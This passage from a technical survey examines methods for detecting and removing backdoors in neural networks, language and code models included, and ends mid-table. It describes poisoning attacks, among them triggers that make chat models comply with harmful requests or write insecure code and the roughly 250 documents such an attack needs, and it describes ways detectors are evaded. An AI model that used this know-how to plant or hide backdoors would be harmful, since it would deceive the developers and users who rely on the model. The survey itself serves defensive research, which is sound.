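where $f(x)$ is the activation vector of input $x$, and $c$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance matrix of the reference set. This gives the same result as whitening the vectors with the reference set's covariance and then measuring ordinary distance. The first input is now 4.2/3, or 1.4, from the average, and the second is still 3.5. If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, 37% of clean inputs are at least as far away as (3, 3), but only 0.2% are as far away as (2.5, −2.5).

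Real activation vectors have hundreds of dimensions. If there are fewer trusted inputs than dimensions, the reference set has no variance in some directions, and the formula for the Mahalanobis distance would divide by zero. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, avoid this by mixing the measured covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction. They also use only the three layers that best separate the classes. In twelve tests on film reviews, with three language models and four triggers, the distance alone had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a triggered input above a clean one) between 0.86 and nearly 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also reports that the distance worked well on a simple trigger, but did hardly better than guessing in a harder test.

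### SCAn's online mode

SCAn (2019) can also run on live inputs. The defender first fits SCAn's model of class identity and shared variation to trusted images. When a new image arrives, SCAn adds it to its class, splits that class in two again, and tests again whether two groups fit better than one. It flags the image if the class looks poisoned and the image falls in the group with fewer trusted images.

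Tang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 trusted images and a test set of 4,000, half of them triggered. On traffic signs, they caught 95% of the triggered images with a false alarm rate of 0.2% for an ordinary backdoor and 0.3% for TaCT, their source-specific attack. Catching 99.5% raised those rates to 0.7% and 1.8%, respectively.

However, this mode still relies on a group of triggered images. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 before it can reliably detect the next one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that an intruder could get past a login system dozens of times before then. They also found that SCAn takes 13.6 seconds per image because it has to refit the class each time.

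### Beatrix and products of activations

Beatrix, the method of Ma and colleagues, judges each image separately and takes about 35 millionths of a second. It uses the way activations vary together. A layer of an image classifier usually consists of channels, each of which responds to one feature at every position in the picture. Beatrix multiplies the activations of two channels at each position and adds up the products. Doing this for every pair of channels gives a Gram matrix,

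$$G = vv^\top$$

where $v$ has one row per channel and one column per position. Beatrix repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, usually up to the fourth, which gives more weight to the strongest ones.

The product of two coordinates can reveal an outlier even when each coordinate is ordinary. In the two-dimensional example, both coordinates of (2.5, −2.5) are only 1.1 standard deviations from the average. But their product is −6.25, and fewer than one clean input in 2,000 would have a product that low.

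For each entry of the matrix, the defender calculates the median across the trusted images of the predicted class and the typical distance from that median. A value counts as normal if it lies within ten times that distance of the median. An image's score measures how far its entries fall outside their normal ranges on average. Medians suit a small reference set because one unusual image barely changes them. Ma and colleagues used 30 trusted images per class, and Beatrix could still identify the target class when five of the 30 were poisoned.

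The Beatrix paper tests its detector mainly on an attack that generates a new trigger for every image. Beatrix caught 99.8% of triggered traffic signs and 99.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while SCAn caught 83% and 29%. Beatrix did less well on text and speech. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 90% of inputs with one kind of text trigger, 75% with another, and 78% of speech recordings in which the trigger was a burst of noise.

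Yang and colleagues got much worse results when they used Beatrix to sort training images, again with 30 trusted images per class. On average, it caught 81% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 37% on CIFAR-100 and 54% on Tiny ImageNet. They tested a wider range of attacks, and Beatrix did especially badly on some, such as TaCT and the image-warping attack WaNet.

An attacker who controls training can also penalise differences between the Gram matrices of triggered and clean images. Ma and colleagues emphasise that a penalty strong enough to defeat Beatrix on CIFAR-10 reduces the network's accuracy to 69.5%. A weaker penalty should worry a defender more, because it reduced accuracy only from 93.9% to 89.8% and the trigger worked 94.6% of the time, while Beatrix caught only 52% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%. On traffic signs, Beatrix still caught 94%.

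### BadActs and single neurons

Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, check the neurons of a text classifier one at a time. For each output neuron $i$ of each block of the model, they compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over trusted texts. An input's score is the share of its activations $r_i$ that lie within three standard deviations of the mean:

$$\text{NAS}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i - \mu_i| \leq 3\sigma_i\,\big]$$

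where $N$ is the number of neurons and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A low score is suspicious. BERT, the language model in their tests, has 9,216 such neurons. If the activations followed Gaussian distributions, about 25 of them would be outside their range by chance.

This score would miss the outlier (2.5, −2.5), so it depends on the trigger pushing some individual neurons far from their usual values. Its AUROC averaged 0.958 across 16 tests, compared with 0.861 for an older distance-based method. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure, the last two of which can't be found by searching for a fixed word.

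A detection score can have a high AUROC and still miss most triggered inputs. Hu and colleagues retested the BadActs score with a threshold that rejected about 5% of clean inputs. For film reviews with a rare-word trigger, it missed 0.3% on BERT but 81% to 83% on three other language models, even though its AUROC on those three was between 0.88 and 0.95. Most triggered inputs on those models looked more unusual than most clean inputs, but less unusual than the 5% of clean inputs that set the threshold. Across all the datasets, triggers and models they tested, the BadActs score missed 33% of triggered inputs. Their own method, which combines the Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how the vector changes from layer to layer, missed 6%.

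### A backdoor in an intrusion detector

Grouping can still help with live inputs if the group reveals the trigger. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, show this for a network that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. They name activation clustering and BadActs as the closest relatives of their method, but they cluster the contributions of the input features instead of activation vectors. The network uses ReLU units, so for any one input its output is a simple function of a weighted sum of the features. The contribution of feature $j$ to prediction $i$ is

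$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is its weight for that particular input.

Høyheim and colleagues put a trigger in 1% of the traffic records and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. The trigger was a maximum time-to-live of 66, when the maximum was otherwise between 62 and 64. Time-to-live is a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The trained network recognised 91% of malicious records without the trigger and 5% with it. Among the records it classified as benign, clustering put 3,233 of the 3,236 with the trigger into one group, and time-to-live was the feature whose contribution differed most between the groups. With a trigger spread over two features, 12% of the triggered records ended up in the main group.

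Once defenders know the trigger, they can block matching records or raise an alert. Høyheim and colleagues also removed the connections through which the trigger acted, and the network again detected 91% of malicious records that carried it. Their method needs no trusted data, but it does need data that contain the trigger, so it can't stop the first attack. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless feature that the network relies on too heavily, so an analyst has to decide which it is. Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a single simulated dataset that they had poisoned themselves.

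For language models, *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference set with a second model. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them. If a trigger changes the large model's behaviour, a clean small model won't predict the change, and the acceptance rate shifts. Monitoring that rate requires no extra model computation.

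### Why most alarms would be false

In the live tests of SCAn and Beatrix, half the inputs were triggered. In practice the share would probably be far smaller. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is triggered, and that a detector catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A million inputs would then give these results:

| | Triggered | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 999,900 |
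| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 100. In general, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs that are triggered, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the false alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct, $f$ has to be about as small as $p$, in this case 1 in 10,000.

None of these detectors has a false alarm rate nearly low enough to be reliable when triggered inputs are rare. In the CIFAR-10 test, 95.4% of Beatrix's alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 4.8% of clean images. If 1 input in 10,000 were triggered, only about 1 alarm in 480 would be correct. For SCAn at its lowest false alarm rate, 0.19%, about 1 alarm in 21 would be correct. A small reference set also can't confirm that a detector is good enough. On 1,000 trusted inputs, a detector would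 probably raise no alarms whether its false alarm rate was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10,000.

If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about half the remaining alarms would be correct. But two detectors that use the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Defenders can also count alarms by class. Among 10,000 false alarms, 99 real ones would be hard to notice, because the number of false alarms varies by about 100 by chance. But if a model has 43 equally common classes and assigns every triggered input to the same one, that class would normally have about 233 false alarms, give or take 15, so 99 more would stand out.

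Ma and colleagues similarly use accumulated results to test whether the flagged and unflagged inputs in a class come from different distributions. On traffic sign networks with image-specific triggers, this test detected 95% of the target classes, and 87% of the classes it marked as targets were correct. Activation clustering detected 74% of the target classes, but only 6% of the classes it marked were correct.

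### Harmless oddities and stale references

These detectors measure how unusual an input is, and many unusual inputs are harmless. A stop sign half covered in snow may be as far from the reference set as one with a trigger sticker. Yang and colleagues note that a small reference set leaves some harmless variation unexplained. Their method therefore examines only classes whose shared shift is much larger than that of other classes. Without that step, it flagged 47% to 63% of clean images.

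Some triggers make an input unusual whether or not the model has a backdoor. Yi and colleagues suggest that rewriting a text in biblical style shifts it away from the normal data, and models without a backdoor were less accurate on such texts. A detector might therefore flag real scripture even when the model has no backdoor.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines chat models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations close to those of benign requests, so a defender whose reference set consists of benign requests might find nothing unusual about it.

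A reference set also goes out of date. Fine-tuning a model changes its activation vectors, so the defender has to run the trusted inputs through the new version. Changes in the inputs are harder to deal with. For example, each router reduces a packet's time-to-live by one, so a harmless change of route could produce values that the reference set doesn't contain. Adding recent live inputs keeps the set current, but an attacker could slip triggered inputs in among them.

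### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response is to reject the input or send it to a person. In the example above, that would mean about 10,000 rejections or reviews per million inputs. False alarms are a familiar problem in network security too. Høyheim and colleagues cite a 2022 study of analysts' views on alarms, which has "99% false positives" in its title.

Yi and colleagues repair flagged inputs instead. They move each abnormal activation back to the edge of a normal range and let the model finish its computation. They make the ranges as narrow as they can without losing much accuracy on trusted texts. A clean input usually keeps its correct label after the repair, so they can tolerate flagging 20% of clean inputs. Accuracy on clean texts averaged 93.1%, compared with 94.3% for models that had not been attacked. But triggers still worked 24% of the time on average, and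 58% in the worst case.

Hu and colleagues use flagged inputs to remove the backdoor from the model. They fine-tune a copy to give different answers from the original on flagged inputs and correct answers on trusted ones. In 16 tests on film reviews, this reduced attack success to 5.8% or less, with accuracy on clean reviews between 84% and 92%. But if 99 of every 100 flagged inputs were clean, the fine-tuning would mostly train the copy to replace correct answers with wrong ones. A defender would first have to narrow down the flagged inputs, for instance to those in a class with far more of them than usual.

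## Do these methods work on language and code models?

Most results so far come from classifiers, which assign one label to each input. Even Chen and colleagues' film review network only classified reviews as positive or negative. Many current models instead write text or code, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To apply activation clustering or spectral signatures to such a model, a defender has to decide which examples to compare and which activation vectors to take from each.

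### Choosing the examples and the vectors

Both methods examine one class at a time, which concentrates the poison and keeps differences between classes from hiding it. Free text has no classes. If the defender compares all the examples at once, poison that makes up 1% of the set isn't concentrated, and differences in topic, language and length can hide it. A set of chat examples might include recipes, French homework and Python scripts, each forming its own group. K-means with two groups tends to split the examples along the largest division, which will often be between topics.

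When a task has no natural classes, a defender can sometimes build a substitute. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied activation clustering to speech models whose tasks included estimating a speaker's age. The attacker wanted the model to answer 25, so the researchers treated everyone aged 18 to 32 as the target class. A real defender couldn't choose the range this way without knowing the attacker's target.

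It is also less obvious which vectors to cluster. An image classifier's last hidden layer produces one vector per image, but a language model produces one per token at every layer, so a 500-token text in a 32-layer model has 16,000. Some researchers join the vectors of all tokens into one long vector. The trigger then affects different coordinates depending on where it appears, which should make the poisoned examples less similar to one another. Others use only the vector of the prompt's last token. The trigger affects that vector only if the model has carried information about the trigger forward to the last token.

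Rare poison is hard to find among natural groups even when the clustering doesn't use activations. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) clustered 10,000 examples from a Chinese–English translation set by the words they contained. As the poison rate fell from 5% to 1%, clustering alone wrongly flagged many more clean examples, so the paper filters the data before clustering. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) replaces activations with gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights in training, and reports that poisoned and clean examples separate clearly. The 2025 paper found this method unstable for some trigger types.

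### Triggers in source code

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, tested both methods on small language models for source code. The models summarised functions in English or suggested names for them. The first trigger was a fixed piece of dead code, which doesn't affect what the program does. The second was dead code generated at random from a grammar. The third, their own adaptive trigger, renamed the variables differently in every program. They chose the new names by searching for ones that pushed a separate small model's output towards the attacker's target.

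Spectral signatures found most of the poisoned examples when the trigger was dead code, but far fewer when it was renamed variables. The researchers removed as many examples as had been poisoned, and averaged the results over versions that used one, two or three directions. For summaries, the method found 95% of the poisoned examples with either the fixed or the random dead-code trigger, and 1.4% with the adaptive trigger, which renames variables. For function names, it found 89% with the fixed trigger, 75% with the random one and 30% with the adaptive one. Three programmers who searched by eye did about as well, finding all of the fixed triggers, 89% of the random ones and 4% of the adaptive ones.

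Detection could also fail abruptly as poisoned examples became rarer. With random dead code as the trigger in the summary task, the spectral method found 91% of the poisoned examples when they made up 1% of the training set, but none when they made up 0.5%.

Activation clustering failed on all three triggers in tests by Yang, Xu and colleagues. They joined each input's token vectors into a list of nearly 200,000 numbers, used PCA to reduce each list to three numbers, and split the whole dataset into two groups. The original method used a different technique to reduce the activations to ten components, and split each class separately. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the smaller group contained 36% to 48% of the data, and at most 12% of that group was poisoned.

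However, the poison did not always scatter. With random dead code in the summary task, the smaller group contained 42% of the data, and 12.25% of that group was poison. This poison made up about 5% of the whole set, which was all the poison there was. With the fixed trigger, all the poison was in the larger group. Apparently, the poisoned examples had stayed together, but k-means had split the data along some larger natural difference and left them on one side. The results for function names were more mixed.

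### Retuning spectral signatures for code

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested whether better settings would improve the spectral method. They used the same three kinds of trigger to make models summarise any triggered Python function with a sentence saying that it loads safely from disk. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set with each trigger, and all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. Against each attack they tried 28 versions of the method, varying the number of directions, the model that supplied the vectors, and whether to delete 10% or 15% of the data.

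At a poison rate of 1%, the usual ten-direction setting and the best setting both reduced attack success to zero for every trigger. The table shows attack success after retraining at the higher rates.

| Trigger | 5% poison, usual setting | 5% poison, best setting | 10% poison, usual setting | 10% poison, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 98% | 28% | 100% | 42% |
| Random dead code | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99% |
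| Adaptive | 0% | 0% | 39% | 14% |

The paper counts six attacks for which the usual setting was not the best, but attack success differed in only five. Surprisingly, the defence did best against the rarest poison. A likely reason is that every setting in the search deleted at least 10% of the data. At a poison rate of 1%, deleting 10% removes ten times as much data as there is poison, but at a rate of 10%, it removes all the poison only if the ranking is perfect.

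Using more directions clearly helped at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, where attack success averaged 11% with ten or more directions and 98% with one to three. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions gave slightly better averages, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

Le and colleagues picked the best setting for each attack after measuring attack success, so these results show how much better the method could do rather than what a defender should expect. They looked for an easier way to choose settings and found that the share of clean examples in the remaining data predicted attack success much better than the share of poison removed. But a defender can't calculate either without knowing which examples are poisoned. Le and colleagues also suggest guessing the poison rate from test scores, because a heavily poisoned model scores unusually well on test data from the same poisoned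 source. At 10% poison, the score for summaries rose from about 18 to 26.

The adaptive trigger was the easiest to disable here, although it was the hardest to detect in 2023. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the best settings reduced the poison to about 0.3% with the adaptive trigger, which then stopped working. They reduced it to about 0.2% with the fixed trigger, which still worked 28% of the time. Models seem to need more examples to learn a more varied trigger.

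Le and colleagues also ran a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, after poisoning 1% of its data. Using 50 directions instead of 10 reduced attack success from 100% to 50% for random dead code and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger. Given these round figures, the test probably used very few cases. The fixed trigger worked every time under both settings, even though less than 0.1% of the remaining examples were poisoned.

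### Poison without a trigger

Some attackers don't add anything to the input. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta studied training examples that pair a description of a programming task with Python code. The attack leaves the description unchanged and replaces the secure code with code that does the same job but has a security flaw. The model then tends to write insecure code for similar requests.

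Improta poisoned between 5% and 20% of a training set of 1,200 examples and tested three models. For activation clustering, she combined two ways of compressing the activation vectors, PCA and t-SNE, with two clustering algorithms, k-means and agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. No combination was consistently best. The highest F1 score for activation clustering was 0.40, with 20% of the examples poisoned, and the highest for spectral signatures was 0.34. Flagging every example at 20% poisoning would score 0.33.

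On the clean training set, results depended heavily on the combination. One wrongly flagged 1% of the examples, while another flagged 61% for the same model. Always treating the smaller group as poison would flag at most half of the examples, so Improta must have chosen the suspicious group in some other way.

If training groups poisoned examples together by amplifying a trigger, we should expect poor results when there is no trigger. But the test of spectral signatures was also harder than necessary because it used vectors from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description. A description produces the same vector whether the code paired with it is secure or not, so the method could only detect differences in which descriptions the attacker had chosen. A program that searches the code for known security flaws did better than either activation method, with an F1 score of 0.70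 at 20% poison. At 5%, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, got similar results for a chat model. They made 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on 1,000 normal examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The poisoning made each model insert content such as a particular name whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. An auditor who didn't know the task had to find it among 141 candidates by looking for the largest changes from the original model. The right task ranked in the top three for 73 of the 108 models when the auditor compared next-token probabilities, but for only 25 when the auditor compared hidden activations.

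Sun and colleagues identified the task from activations in all 108 cases when they used models fine-tuned on clean data as an additional reference. But in three further tests, one such comparison also ranked the task first for a clean model trained on that task, so the comparison was probably detecting the training rather than the poison. They also tried an activation-based score for how unusual a single response was, but its AUROC for recognising responses with the planted content was 0.519, hardly better than guessing.

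### A model poisoned during preference training

Developers often finish a chat model by training it to give answers that people rate highly. An attacker who can alter the ratings can reward harmful answers whenever the prompt contains a trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model backdoored this way, which refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

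They took 313 harmful prompts and had another model write a harmless prompt with similar wording for each. They then added the trigger to the harmful ones. For every prompt, they recorded each layer's activation vector at the point where the answer begins, joined these vectors into one, and reduced it to two dimensions with PCA. The triggered prompts separated from the rest when all 313 were in the data, but not when only 10 were.

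PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and a rare group adds little variance. Triggered prompts made up a third of the data in the first case and 1.6% in the second, so by the formula for the variance of a mixture, their contribution fell by a factor of 14. Harmful and harmless prompts were about equally common, which maximizes the variance from the difference between them. With 10 triggered prompts, the trigger would have to shift the vector about four times as far as the distance between harmful and harmless prompts to contribute as much variance. The problem is harder in real traffic, where topics vary much more than in these matched pairs.

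Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a benchmark on recognising concepts in text, in which PCA's F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.04 when the share of relevant examples dropped from 50% to 1%. Sparse autoencoders, which split activation vectors into many learned features, also did worse on the rarer concepts.

Their own method, WeightWatch, gets its directions from the weights, so it doesn't need any triggered examples to find them. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one:

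$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ then gives the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. The method keeps the top 20 directions for each of two weight matrices per layer. While the model is in use, the method measures how closely each token's activation vector aligns with each direction and records the lowest and highest values seen on normal inputs. It flags any input with a value outside this range and then widens the range to include that value.

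The false alarm rate falls as the method processes more inputs. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$th one sets a new high or low along a given direction is at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the rate is at most about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations in eight of them, with false alarm rates below 1%. It flagged 67% in the ninth, and they attribute the lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the normal data. On five models poisoned during preference training, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered inputs. A simpler method, which measured how far the activations had moved from those of the original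 model, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%.

WeightWatch needs the weights of the original model, and it can only find what fine-tuning added. Its results ranged from perfect to nearly random when it used the weights of the fine-tuned model alone. Because WeightWatch widens the range after every alarm, later uses of a trigger that has already set off an alarm may fall within the new range and go unnoticed. The reported rates therefore apply to a trigger's first appearance.

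### Planting a backdoor to remove another

The position of triggered inputs in activation space can help a defender remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a chat model trained to begin its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contained a phrase about the year 2024. In a t-SNE plot of the last layer, prompts with the trigger formed a group away from the clean ones. The researchers then planted two backdoors of their own, with different triggers that both produced the answer "What can I say". After this, prompts with the original trigger lay close to prompts with the new ones in the last layer, but there was no clear pattern in a middle layer.

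Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting. The new training was strong enough to make the old trigger produce the new answer too, and prompts that lead to the same answer have similar vectors in the last layer. They strengthen the effect by adding a loss term that pulls the two planted groups together. They then train the model to respond normally to the planted triggers, which largely disables the unknown one as well.

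In tests with three models and three trigger lengths, the attack success rate fell from 88–100% to an average of 4.4%, and accuracy on the normal task hardly changed. An experiment on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, supports the idea that the backdoors came to share a mechanism. Before the planting, disabling a single head in the layer most important to the original trigger reduced that trigger's success by about 40%. Afterwards, the most important layer was the same one as for the planted backdoors, and disabling a single head there reduced the original trigger's success by about 94%.

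This method removes backdoors rather than detecting them, and the defender can apply it without knowing whether the model has one. The separate group in the last layer is also weaker evidence for clustering than a similar gap in a poisoned classifier, where both groups get the same label. Here the triggered prompts lead to an answer that no clean prompt gets, and vectors in the last layer would differ for that reason alone.

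The same point may explain why triggered requests moved closer to harmless ones in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. The trigger in that paper makes the model comply, as it does with harmless requests, so the vectors should become more alike. A defender can therefore expect triggered inputs to stand out more when the attacker wants an unusual answer than when the attacker wants the model to comply with requests it should refuse.

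A scanner Microsoft released in February 2026 instead examines a finished model, without any training data, and tries to reconstruct the trigger. Backdoored models often reproduce parts of their poisoned training examples when prompted with the special markers of their chat format. The scanner searches this output for fragments that attract the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its responses unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms, but it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure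 code. Triggers that consist of a topic may be harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the obsession.

### 250 documents among millions

The attacks on code models poisoned at least 0.5% of the training data. For a large language model trained on web text, 0.5% would be an enormous number of documents, but attackers seem to need far fewer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiments so far on how many poisoned documents an attack needs (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving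 larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The backdoor in the 250-document attack has a very simple effect, and they did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened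 a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

A constant number of poisoned documents is bad news for methods that rely on variance, because their share shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose a training set has 10 million documents, a figure chosen only for illustration, and 250 are poisoned. The poisoned share is then 0.0025%. By the lemma of Tran and colleagues, spectral signatures are sure to separate the two groups if the distance between their means is at least

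$$\sqrt{\frac{6}{0.000025}}\,\sigma \approx 490\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. In their own image experiments, the means were only about 4σ to 6σ apart.

The spectral method might still succeed at a smaller distance than the lemma requires, as it did on images. Other methods depend less on the poisoned share. In Wang and colleagues' theorem about whitened data, cutting the poisoned share from 10% to 0.0025% raises the required distance by a factor of at most 2.1. However, at 0.0025% the theorem would require about $10^{17}$ examples for vectors of 50 numbers, so it offers no guarantee here either.

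A real dataset of this size would probably also contain many harmless groups of a few hundred similar documents, such as copies of a licence or pages from the same small website. Even if a method found every such group, the defender would still have to work out which one was planted. But the defender doesn't need to find all the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and 100 are too few, removing 150 should be sufficient, and wrongly deleting 1% of the clean text might be acceptable. An attacker who expected such a filter could add more poisoned documents.

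Fine-tuning sets are an easier case because they are much smaller. With 250 poisoned examples, the lemma requires a distance of 15.5σ in a set of 10,000 and 49σ in a set of 100,000. The defender can also train the model several times, and usually has the original model for comparison, as WeightWatch requires. If the fine-tuning data cover a few known tasks, the defender can examine each task separately, which restores some of the advantage that class labels give in image datasets.

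## Is it better to compare whole activation vectors or their parts?

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and the Mahalanobis distance all treat an activation vector as a single point and compare it with other points, which doesn't require knowing what any of its numbers mean. Another approach breaks the vector into parts that ideally have separate meanings, such as "French text" or "refusal", and looks for parts that behave oddly. In the few direct comparisons, using the parts was at best modestly better for telling triggered inputs from clean ones. The parts are more useful for finding out how a backdoor works and for switching it off.

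The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature, and $f_j$ is its strength in this vector. Training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$. The first term keeps $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. The dictionary for one model in the tests below has about 65,000 features, although the model's vectors have only 4,096 numbers. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is strong.

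### Why whole vectors are enough for sorting

A defender needs only some difference between poisoned and clean data to separate them, and no single feature has to show it. In the imaginary network with one neuron each for planes, cars and birds, a plane with a weak trigger had the vector (4, 0, 4). Clean planes also have a 4 in the first position and clean birds have a 4 in the last, so each part looks normal and only the combination is odd.

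The difference may also be spread across many features. Suppose the poisoned mean is 4 standard deviations from the clean one, with the shift divided evenly among 100 independent features. Each feature then shifts by only $4/\sqrt{100} = 0.4$ standard deviations. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are $D$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The AUROC is therefore 0.61 for any one feature and 0.998 for the projection onto the line joining the two means.

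Comparing parts works better when the whole shift falls on one feature. With 1,000 features, a detector that adds up all the squared deviations, as the Mahalanobis distance does, would then have an AUROC of only about 0.60, because variation in the other 999 features hides the shift. Looking at the right feature alone would give 0.998. But a defender with enough poisoned examples can find that feature's direction without a dictionary, as SPECTRE does.

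A dictionary can also lack the feature that matters. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* gives the example of an autoencoder for a chat model that struggles to find features for refusal because its training data resembled the base model's. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors, in which three Latin-sounding words make an English text continue in French or German. When they trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, some features in a middle layer still distinguished triggered prompts fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 82% for French and 91% for German. In a later layer, the best French score was 17%.

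Some of these dictionaries lost most or all of the backdoor. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activation vectors with the autoencoder's copies, the trigger made the model switch to French only 16% of the time in one case, and never made it switch to German in another. A defender who searched those copies for the trigger would have been examining vectors that had lost most of its effect.

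### What a group of vectors leaves unexplained

A defender who finds a suspicious group still doesn't know what the trigger is, how it changes the output, or how to remove the behaviour without further training. Averaging the group's images or listing its typical words may reveal the trigger, but this works less well when the trigger is faint or changes from one example to the next.

Features don't necessarily explain the backdoor either, even when they detect its trigger. Antoun and colleagues found features in the output of an attention layer that identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing features there didn't stop the switch to French, and strengthening them caused it at most 2% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much larger effects. Removing a selected set cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and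 strengthening a single feature produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. For German, removing features found by a similar autoencoder stopped the switch completely, but strengthening one never caused it. Strengthening a feature from an autoencoder trained on text without the triggers did cause it, on 93% of prompts without the trigger.

These findings are much more specific than any a cluster can provide. But Antoun and colleagues chose the features by comparing prompts they knew contained the trigger with prompts that didn't. For most of these results, they had also put the trigger into about 1% of the autoencoder's training data.

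### Features that several backdoors share

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could still use features if different backdoors relied on the same ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features in Qwen3-8B, a chat model. They made seven backdoored versions, with triggers that made the model, for example, comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a fixed threat or misjudge the sentiment of a text.

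For three of the backdoors, they ran the original and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and measured how much each feature changed on average:

$$\Delta_i = E\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{original}}\right]$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. They listed the ten features that changed most for each backdoor, and five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. With 65,000 features to choose from, chance would almost never produce even one such match. However, similar fine-tuning might change the same features even without planting a backdoor, and the original model had not gone through any of it.

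Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested whether the features control behaviour. They subtracted a feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts and measured how much attack success dropped. They repeated the test with a whole-vector direction, which is the difference between the average activation vectors on triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor. The table compares that direction with one of the better features.

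| Backdoor | Drop with feature 33881 | Drop with mean difference |
|---|---|---|
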